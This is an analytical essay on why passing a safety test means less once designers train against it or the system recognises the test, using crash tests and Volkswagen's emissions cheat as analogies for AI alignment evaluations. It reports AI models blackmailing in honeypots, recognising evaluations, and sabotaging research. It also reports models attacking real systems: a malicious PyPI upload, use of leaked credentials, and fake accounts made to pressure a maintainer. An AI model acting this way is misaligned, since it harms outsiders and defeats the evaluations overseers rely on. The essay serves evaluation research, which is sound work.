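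| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | slightly more |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | substantially more |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | substantially more |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more |

The RAV4's door came open, and the Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) attributes the difference in protection mainly to greater intrusion on the right.

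When engineers removed the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. But carmakers can strengthen a cabin invisibly, by changing a material or adding a few millimetres of thickness. IIHS thinks the makers of the Forester and the CX-5 probably did this on the driver's side only.

Some of the gap may have causes other than designing to the test. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side, and the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be ordinary variation between tests. IIHS had also picked vehicles that did well on the driver's side, so a few would probably have done worse in any second test. None of this is likely to explain a 13-inch difference. But seven vehicles of one type are too few to estimate how common the problem was. Three were marginal or poor, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 75%.

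IIHS also ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both earned good ratings. Becky Mueller, the study's lead author, wasn't surprised. Carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the moderate-overlap test on the right-hand side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers had no similar incentive to protect both sides. The RAV4 therefore did well on the right in the moderate-overlap test but poorly in the small-overlap test, which had not been routinely run on that side.

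The carmakers were partly following advice from IIHS, which had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles quickly, according to David Zuby, then its chief research officer. Drivers benefited, judging by the 12% lower death risk in good-rated vehicles. IIHS then made a good or acceptable passenger-side rating a condition of its top award for 2018. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (October 2017) reported that ten midsize cars had earned a good passenger-side rating, and The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the midsize cars tested had a marginal or poor structure. By 2023, virtually every vehicle was earning a good rating on the passenger side too.

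### What a pass is worth after the fix

Before 2012, carmakers had little reason to make one front corner stronger than the other for this kind of crash, so a good result on the left would have been fairly strong evidence about the right. Once carmakers were designing for the test, they could get the same result by strengthening only the left. The rating still described the tested crash accurately, but it was weaker evidence about other crashes.

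The same thing happens whenever designers use a test to find and fix faults. A test they haven't seen works like a sample of the design's weaknesses. After they fix the ones it reveals, the remaining weaknesses are mostly ones the test can't detect.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, illustrates this with an invented AI example. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that reliably behaves as intended, but only one idea in ten works. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If it trains 100 models, each on an idea picked at random, the expected results are:

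| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned models | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned models | 9 | 81 |

Suppose the developer runs the test only after training and throws away every model that fails. A model that passes then has a 9/18 = 50% chance of being aligned. Now suppose the developer uses the test during training and adjusts each model until it passes. If a misaligned model can learn to pass without becoming aligned, all 100 models will pass but only 10 will be aligned, so the chance falls to 10%.

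The 10% assumes that training against the test never fixes the underlying problem. We can relax this by supposing that it truly repairs a share r of the 81 misaligned models that failed, and merely teaches the rest to pass:

P(aligned given a pass) = (10 + 81r) / 100

If r is 0.5, the chance is about 50%, the same as when the developer saves the test for the end. If r is 0.9, it rises to 83%. Training against a test can therefore be the better choice when most of the repairs are real. But all 100 models pass regardless of r, so the developer can no longer use this test to measure r and needs a different one.

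Saving the test for the end also has drawbacks. Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that does. One commenter on the post expects training ideas to succeed or fail together, which would make throwing models away less helpful. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should train on some measures of alignment and keep others in reserve, since their ability to measure alignment depends on what they leave out of training.

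### How Anthropic reduced blackmail

Anthropic faced this choice after its 2025 study. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chats and included no tool use. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. In one scenario, for example, the model misbehaved more when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

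They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and tested it on honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The rates below are averages over three honeypots, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amount of training text is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training data | Resembles the test? | Misbehaviour rate |
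|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model resists temptation (30 million tokens) | Yes | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | Yes | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples (85 million tokens) | Yes | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | No | about 1% |

The first set of similar scenarios helped surprisingly little, given that every example showed the model doing the right thing. To get more ethical reasoning, the researchers instructed the model to, for instance, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They then removed these instructions before training on its responses.

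In the advice data, the model only has to discuss a dilemma that the user faces. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold and instead suggests ways to speed up approval. The quality of the answers mattered as much as the subject. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

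The models in the last two rows of the table have about the same honeypot score, but they behaved differently in Kutasov and colleagues' automated audit, in which another AI model puts the tested model through a wide range of situations. Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result. Nobody could have told the two models apart from their honeypot scores alone, just as a buyer couldn't have told the Tucson from the RAV4 by their driver's-side ratings.

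Other training data unrelated to blackmail also helped. In a separate experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after the researchers trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In related experiments, models trained on such documents kept their advantage during later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good responses.

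### The released models

Anthropic trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the honeypots. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on that model's testing, reports that the model took a deceptive action in response to two of about 52,000 honeypot prompts. But the prompts were many variants of a few situations, so the result is good evidence about those situations and much weaker evidence about others.

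The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of the same model in its own scenarios, in which a model learns that it will be replaced. It acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 and about 30% as often as Claude Opus 4.1. This improvement is far smaller than the fall from 22% to 2 in 52,000. The comparison is rough, because AISI's results were preliminary and it counted a broader range of behaviour, including some cases in which the model resisted replacement because it doubted that the order was legitimate.

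Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* does not treat the model's almost perfect score as assurance of safety, mainly because the model often recognised the scenarios as tests, but it adds that a poor score would have been concerning. Similarly, when a test has guided a design, a failure still reveals a fault, but a pass reveals little about whether other faults remain.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped the honeypot-like scenarios from training and used data in which users face ethical dilemmas. The model scored 0% on the blackmail evaluation, which is stronger evidence than Sonnet 4.5's score because the training did not imitate the test. In the broader automated audit, with about 1,800 conversations per model, Opus 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour was more than 60% lower than Opus 4.1's. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5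 in situations far from its training data.

Anthropic changed other parts of the training too, so the audit comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the change of data. Haiku 4.5, which did train on similar scenarios, had the second-best score in that audit.

The blackmail evaluation wasn't fully independent of Opus 4.5's training either. The researchers tried many sets of training data and judged them by the honeypot scores. Choosing the set with the best score makes that score look too good. Suppose 20 sets all produce models with a true misbehaviour rate of 3%, and each model gets 100 test runs. The chance that at least one model shows no misbehaviour is 62%. Anthropic can reduce this error by running more tests, but it might still favour data that happen to suit these three honeypots. The problem is milder than training on the scenarios themselves, and the Alignment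 Forum post makes a similar point about image classifiers, whose developers routinely choose between versions by their test scores.

### Repair or patch?

Claude models with near-perfect blackmail scores still failed in the new scenarios that Lynch and colleagues wrote in 2026. When grading other models, for example, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of attempts. This could mean that Anthropic patched a single scenario and left the models as willing as before to override people when they disagree.

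It is also possible that Anthropic repaired a general willingness to harm people for self-preservation or an assigned goal, and that the new failures have other causes. In the grading test, the models were mostly protecting behaviour they considered ethical, and in the fraud scenario they were obeying a user. The researchers were also searching for failures, and a determined search would probably find some in any model. The study included no Claude model older than Opus 4.5, so it can't show whether these failures became more or less common after the new training. Running the same scenarios on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 would help settle this.

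A patch should lower the failure rate much more in the scenarios that guided training than in scenarios the developer held out. Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern fairly well. Opus 4.5 looks more like a partial repair, since it improved in a broad audit without training on honeypots. But Anthropic designed and ran that audit, and a held-out scenario stops being independent once the developer starts changing the training in response to its results.

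Newly written tests can also reveal faults that a repair has caused. While auditing an early version of Opus 4.5, Anthropic had the model search the web for recent research on how AI models work internally. The auditor supplied invented search results reporting that Anthropic had closed its own team in the field amid a scandal. The model knew that the user couldn't see these reports, but it described progress in the field without mentioning them. Anthropic thinks the likely cause was training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as web pages. That training had taught the model to ignore suspicious search results, and it apparently learned not to mention them either. Anthropic found only two such omissions and did not consider them very worrying, but the same habit would have counted as a success in a test of resistance to prompt injection.

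Claude models kept scoring zero on blackmail even when Anthropic's assessment of their risk rose. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* quotes the company as rating the model's overall alignment risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview".

Field data would be the most convincing evidence, but Anthropic knew of no real blackmail attempts even before it changed the training, so counting them can't show an improvement. The company would have to track a more common behaviour that might have the same cause, such as agents working around restrictions, and compare how often older and newer models do it in deployment on similar work. When Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5 internally for programming, an automated monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions. Anthropic found little concerning behaviour and no increase over earlier models, but ordinary programming rarely gives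 a model a reason to threaten anyone.

Even for cars, the field evidence covers only some of the changes carmakers made. Teoh and Monfort studied only drivers' deaths, so we can't tell from their results how many lives carmakers saved by strengthening the passenger side.

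## What happens when the system under test can recognise the test?

The estimates so far mostly assume that a product will behave in use as it did in the test whenever it meets the same conditions. A car that is strong only on the driver's side fits this assumption, since it will perform the same way in the same crash on the road as in the laboratory. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that violated it, with engine software that recognised an emissions test and fully controlled pollution only while the test lasted. AI models can often recognise a test too, without anyone having programmed them to.

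### Volkswagen's diesel engines

In an official US emissions test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When these matched the official procedure, the emission controls worked properly. At other times the software made them less effective, and the car emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

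Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test would not have revealed it, because the cars would have passed again. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road too.

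The California Air Resources Board tested Volkswagen cars in the laboratory after a recall that was supposed to fix their high emissions on the road. When its engineers repeatedly drove one part of the official test cycle, emissions climbed, even though the exhaust system was warm enough to clean them. This was stronger evidence that the cars could recognise a test than high emissions on the road, because hills and hard acceleration can make any engine dirtier. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to using software that recognised the test, and about 11 million of its cars worldwide had it.

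The EPA then told carmakers that it would also test cars under other conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet, without announcing which ones. The European Union had been preparing a road test before the scandal, and required it for new models from September 2017, in addition to the laboratory test. At first the road test allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, so regulators accepted some difference between test and use but measured and capped it.

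Volkswagen's rule for recognising the emissions test was written in code, so people could find it. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues extracted the software from engine controllers and identified the code that compared a drive with the official test. A language model has no such line of code, but it may learn from its training data what tests look like and behave differently in them without anyone having intended it. It may behave better in tests than in real use, but it may also behave worse if it treats the situation as fictional, because no real person could be hurt.

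### The missing ratio

To allow for this, the exposure identity needs a correction. For a set of conditions s, let

k(s) = P(failure given s, in use) / P(failure given s, in test)

The deployment rate is then

deployment rate = Σₛ P(s) × k(s) × P(failure given s, in test)

If the model behaves the same way in both settings, k is 1 and drops out. k is above 1 if the model behaves better in tests, which makes it look safer than it is, and below 1 if it behaves worse in tests. For the Jetta, the equivalent ratio of emissions was at least 15, since the car met the limit in the laboratory but emitted at least 15 times the limit on the road.

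### Asking a model whether the scenario is real

In one experiment from its 2025 blackmail study, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real in 107 (21.4%), stated that it was an evaluation in 324 (64.8%), and didn't commit to either in the other 69. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real, compared with 6.5% of those where it called it an evaluation.

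If these statements reflect what drives the model's behaviour, k could be well above 1 for this scenario. But the comparison isn't a randomised experiment. Anthropic used the same prompt in all 500 runs, and the groups depend on what the model wrote in each run. Runs in which it called the situation real may also have differed from the others in another way that affected whether it blackmailed.

In this invented example, the model's opinion has no effect. Half of the 500 runs, by chance, follow a careful line of reasoning, and the other half follow a hasty one. Careful runs never end in blackmail, and hasty runs end in it 60% of the time, whatever the model has said about the situation.

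| Type of run | Says "evaluation" | Says "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (250 runs) | 225 runs, 0 blackmail | 25 runs, 0 blackmail |
| Hasty (250 runs) | 50 runs, 30 blackmail | 200 runs, 120 blackmail |
| Blackmail rate | 11% | 53% |

The gap is nearly as large as the one Anthropic found, but it arises only because careful reasoning makes a model more likely both to suspect a test and to show restraint. Causation could also run the other way, since a model already inclined to blackmail might describe the situation as real to justify acting. Anthropic cautions against taking such statements at face value.

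Asking the question also changed what it was meant to measure. Even if the model had blackmailed in all 69 undecided runs, its overall rate would have been 30%, compared with 86% or more without the question. Anthropic suggests that the model normally assumes a situation is real unless a prompt raises the issue. That would help explain the high original rate, but not why the model blackmailed in only 55% of the runs in which it decided the situation was real. The model may still have had some doubt, or being told to deliberate may have made it more careful.

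A better experiment would have the researchers, not the model, decide which runs count as tests. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, the study that varied the stated probability of an audit, came close by adding a condition in which the prompt called the scenario a behavioural evaluation. Claude Opus 4 hardly changed its behaviour in that condition. DeepSeek-R1 misbehaved somewhat less, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved as rarely as it did when the prompt said an audit was very likely.

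The result for Opus 4 is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of 55.1% against 6.5%, in which recognising a test is enough to stop this model from blackmailing people. If that were so, telling it about the test should have helped. The careful-and-hasty explanation would account for both findings. They would also make sense if a model doesn't believe everything in its prompt and is influenced more by conclusions it reaches itself.

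As the stated probability of an audit rose, the models misbehaved less and discussed the audit more in their reasoning. Threatening other consequences, such as layoffs among the engineers or the deactivation of other copies of the agent, had no consistent effect. A test may suggest closer supervision than an agent would have in an ordinary office, so a model that behaves better when it expects someone to check its work could have a k above 1 even if it never suspects that a scenario is invented.

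### How often can models recognise a test?

Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In one, they gave a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from an evaluation or from real use. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seems to have recognised most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

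A model may be able to recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working. The second measure was how often the model's reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment. It did so in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming and in 0.018% of real conversations. The third, broader measure covered any reasoning about how overseers would judge the result. GPT-5.2 reasoned this way in 62% of the scheming tests and 29% of the tasks in SWE-Bench, a public programming test, but in only 0.12% of real conversations.

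The choice between the first two measures matters enormously. Suppose that a model misbehaves in half of the sessions it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. These are the results for the scheming tests, in which the detector recognised 99.99% of transcripts:

| When the model takes a session to be a test | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate in use | k |
|---|---|---|---|
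| Whenever the detector would | 0.005% | 47% | about 9,500 |
| Only when its reasoning mentions a test | 37% | 50% | 1.4 |

The true value could lie between these or outside them. The detector is given the whole transcript, including what happens after the model has acted, so it has more clues than the model had at the time. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

Some tests are hard for models to distinguish from real use. The deployment simulation that Williams and colleagues built from real conversations was labelled an evaluation only 5.1% of the time, about as often as real use was. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes AISI test software whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment. Such tests remove one reason for k to differ from 1, though a model can also behave differently because the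 simulated tools don't work like the real ones.

Models that recognise a test don't always behave better. In the research-sabotage scenario, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced a suspicion that it was in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, the true rate when it voiced suspicion could be anywhere from about 30 percentage points lower than when it didn't to 45 points higher. Gemini also accounted for 11 of the 12 covert interventions in the study. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that it voiced suspicion and intervened so often because it recognised the scenario as a test.

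### Suppressing recognition inside the model

Researchers can try to make the model less able to notice a test, instead of making the test more realistic. A language model's internal activity can be written as lists of numbers, and some patterns in them correspond to ideas such as "this situation is fake". In activation steering, researchers add or subtract such a pattern while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. Because the researchers decide which runs to alter, the comparison avoids the sorting problem in the real-or-test experiment.

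Hua, Qin and colleagues tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They first trained a model to behave differently in tests, much as Volkswagen's engineers had programmed their cars to do. The model learned a harmless habit of adding type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects, only when it thought someone was evaluating it. With steering, the model wrote code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The experiment shows that steering can work when researchers already know how the model behaves in deployment, but a habit they trained into a model may be easier to switch off than one it picked up by itself.

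Anthropic applied a similar method to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. Suppressing the patterns associated with fake or suspicious situations made the model misbehave more in some tests, so its good record probably depended partly on recognising them as tests. Anthropic judged the effect too small to overturn its conclusion that the model was safer than its predecessors. Such results are hard to turn into a value of k, because the suppression may also make the model worse at noticing real problems, such as a fraudulent email, which it could still notice in deployment.

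### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

AI models have also made the opposite mistake, treating real people and companies as part of a test. The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records all happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but someone had set up the environment wrongly, so the model could reach the internet.

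In one of these runs, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's live database. Throughout the run, it described its surroundings as a simulation.

Anthropic at first accepted this description, explaining in July that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because the prompt said everything was simulated. By September the company had withdrawn that explanation as too generous. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each of the model's actions, one at a time, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the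 model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue the task.

The company then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. Counting statements such as "this is a test" would therefore have been the wrong way to correct the test result.

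When Anthropic inserted a blunter message saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder that only named systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since reading it.

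For Claude Opus 4.7, another model in these incidents, whether the situation was real mattered much less than whether it had permission. It recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company had agreed to take part. Adding evidence that the business was real made almost no difference, and the model kept interacting with the company's website in about two thirds of replays. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to about a quarter, and most of the remaining interaction was only reading pages.

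### The AISI replay

AISI had its own incident in July 2026, this one involving pressure on a person. Its testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

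Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the attack to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known who the maintainer was. An AI system can hold only a limited amount of text, so during a long task software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools.

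The researchers made up to 16 such edits at once. With about four edits, when asked directly, the model began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. It usually stopped only when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single blunt line stopped the PyPI upload. The two incidents differed in many ways, but one possible reason is that Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while AISI put its edits in a long summary of earlier work. Anthropic's reminders also had less effect as time passed, which suggests that text from much earlier has little influence on a model deep in a task.

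Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked in replays where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test.

They then ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined why the models held back when they did:

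| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
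| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two models scored 0% for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so it might do worse where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, but it belongs to a newer group of Claude models that were much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement in Claude models comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

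They distinguish two kinds of suspicion, which push k in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no real victims, so the test will overstate how often it would attack in deployment. A model that thinks someone is checking its alignment may hold back, so the test will understate it. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% particularly hard to interpret.

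Dismissing every failure in which the model says that nothing is real would be a mistake, because Mythos 5 made the same kind of statement while it was attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has made such a statement.

### Why more test runs don't help

Repeating a test improves only the estimate of P(failure given s, in test), the denominator of k. A million runs without a failure would put the upper limit on the test's failure rate at about 3 in a million. If the model recognised the scenario every time, its failure rate in real use could still be 50%. Volkswagen's cars could likewise have passed a million laboratory tests and still exceeded the emissions limits on the road.

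A high failure rate in a test puts an upper limit on k, because no failure rate can exceed 100%. For Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate of 96%, k can be at most 1/0.96, or about 1.04, so the model could fail much less often in real use than in the test, but hardly more often. For a model that fails in 3% of runs, k could be as high as 33, and for one that never fails, the test sets no upper limit on k.

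The numerator of k has to come from real use. For common kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, the comparison between replayed and real conversations provides it. Williams and colleagues' "environment error" is an estimate of k, and for calculator hacking it was at least 8. The model identified replayed conversations as tests no more often than real ones, so recognition probably didn't cause the difference. A test may therefore need a correction even if the model can't recognise it.

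The AISI incident can't be used to calculate k for a more serious failure. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%) on the real internet and tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated exercises, but it would be wrong to divide 21% by 60% and get 0.35. The 21% covers any action outside the exercise, while the 60% covers only the last stage of an attack, and each simulated exercise began after earlier attempts to solve it had failed. The 43 runs were also tests, although they affected real people.

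For blackmail, there is no figure for the numerator. In the invented fault tree, one session in a billion met all four conditions for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of its test runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in none, but if k is unknown, each model's deployment rate could be anywhere between zero and one attempt per billion sessions. Opus 4.7 is probably safer, given how much Anthropic changed the training between the two models, but the blackmail test alone supports that conclusion only if we assume that the newer model is no better at recognising the test.

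## What if the system or an attacker changes how often dangerous conditions arise?

Even with a correct value of k, forecasting a deployment rate requires P(s), the exposure. A garden pump's exposure to frost depends on the weather, and making the pump better at surviving frost doesn't make frost more common. Exposure to the conditions for AI misconduct is less stable. Users may give an agent more access because it seems reliable, outsiders can send it messages, and the agent can go looking for things by itself.

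### Users who feel safer

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for cars make people drive less carefully. The first federal rules, from 1966, required seat belts and other safety devices. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls that a research assistant looked for the lives these rules had saved and couldn't find any. Crashes had become less harmful but more frequent, and the number of drivers killed had not changed. The annual death rate is the number of crashes per year times the deaths per crash, so if a device halves the deaths per crash and drivers respond by having twice as many crashes, the death rate stays the same. The idea was plausible because how people drive can matter more than a car's design, as the death rates of muscle cars suggest.

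Later studies mostly found a much smaller response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the safety devices' direct benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Seat-belt laws provide a better test because US states introduced them at different times. If belted drivers take more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists should die, since belts don't protect them. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for this theory, although it found that belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA had estimated.

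*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated that analysis with 22 more years of data. Where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, deaths among people in vehicles fell by 5% to 9%. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not change significantly in the main analysis, but they rose in some versions that gave populous states more weight, so a small response by drivers remains possible.

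Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but still expects some response and says the debate is about its size. The response was apparently large in Formula One, where drivers have a strong incentive to turn extra safety into speed. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

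Drivers also adapt to automation. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people drove a Tesla for a month with Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to stay alert. If the car didn't detect hands on the wheel, it displayed a reminder, then escalated to louder warnings if the driver ignored it. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how quickly they needed to respond. They spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else, so the fall in escalated warnings didn't mean they were paying more attention.

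People seem to relax their supervision of AI agents similarly. Anthropic found that its programming agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Sessions without manual approval also increased among customers, though this may partly reflect the default settings, which require approval until the user changes them. But supervision was also lower on complex tasks, where people were involved in 67% of tool calls, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

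Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent's work depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time available and the possible consequences. They were more reluctant to give agents access to sensitive data, so agents' exposure to situations like the blackmail scenario may grow more slowly than their autonomy in programming.

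People can also approve an agent's actions without really supervising it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring an agent more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants approved most of the actions in which an agent overstepped its task.

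The response could be much larger for agents than for cars. People who already drive every day can't easily multiply their exposure by ten. But in the invented fault tree for blackmail, only 1 session in 100 gave the agent unsupervised email, so exposure could still grow 100-fold. If a developer made its model one-tenth as likely to blackmail, and 20 times as many sessions came with email access, the number of blackmail attempts would double.

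Users also judge an agent's safety by the wrong kind of evidence. A driver's sense of safety is at least about crashes, but someone who watches an agent complete 200 tasks learns that it is competent and almost nothing about whether it would use a secret for blackmail. Users can therefore give the agent more access even if its conditional failure rate for blackmail hasn't improved. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes a related side effect of flood defences, where better protection encourages building on flood plains and so increases the damage from floods.

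### Opponents who choose the conditions

The US Department of Homeland Security has estimated the risk of terrorism with this formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

One formula for risk multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs) and consequence (the resulting loss). Threat corresponds to exposure in the exposure identity, and vulnerability to the conditional failure rate. The formula works well for floods, and engineers used an early version for the Thames in the nineteenth century. But Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that it can give mistaken results for terrorism, because it leaves out correlations between its terms and because attackers adapt to what they learn.

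Suppose a warehouse's guards are away one night in ten, and a burglar always succeeds on those nights and always fails on others. The warehouse's average vulnerability is then 10%. If there is one attempt a year, multiplying the attempt rate by the vulnerability gives 0.1 successful burglaries a year. But a burglar who watches the guards will come on a night when they are away, so the true figure is one a year. An analyst could correct the vulnerability to 100%, but that figure would become wrong as soon as the guards changed their routine and the burglar noticed.

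*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how such errors lead to bad decisions. In its example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without any defence, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a conventional analysis recommends defending against it.

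Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will. If it won't, the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time.

| Defence | Expected deaths if B works | Expected deaths if the attacker switches to A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, against B only | 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 120,000 | 180,000 |
| Light, against both | 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000 = 24,000 | 144,000 |

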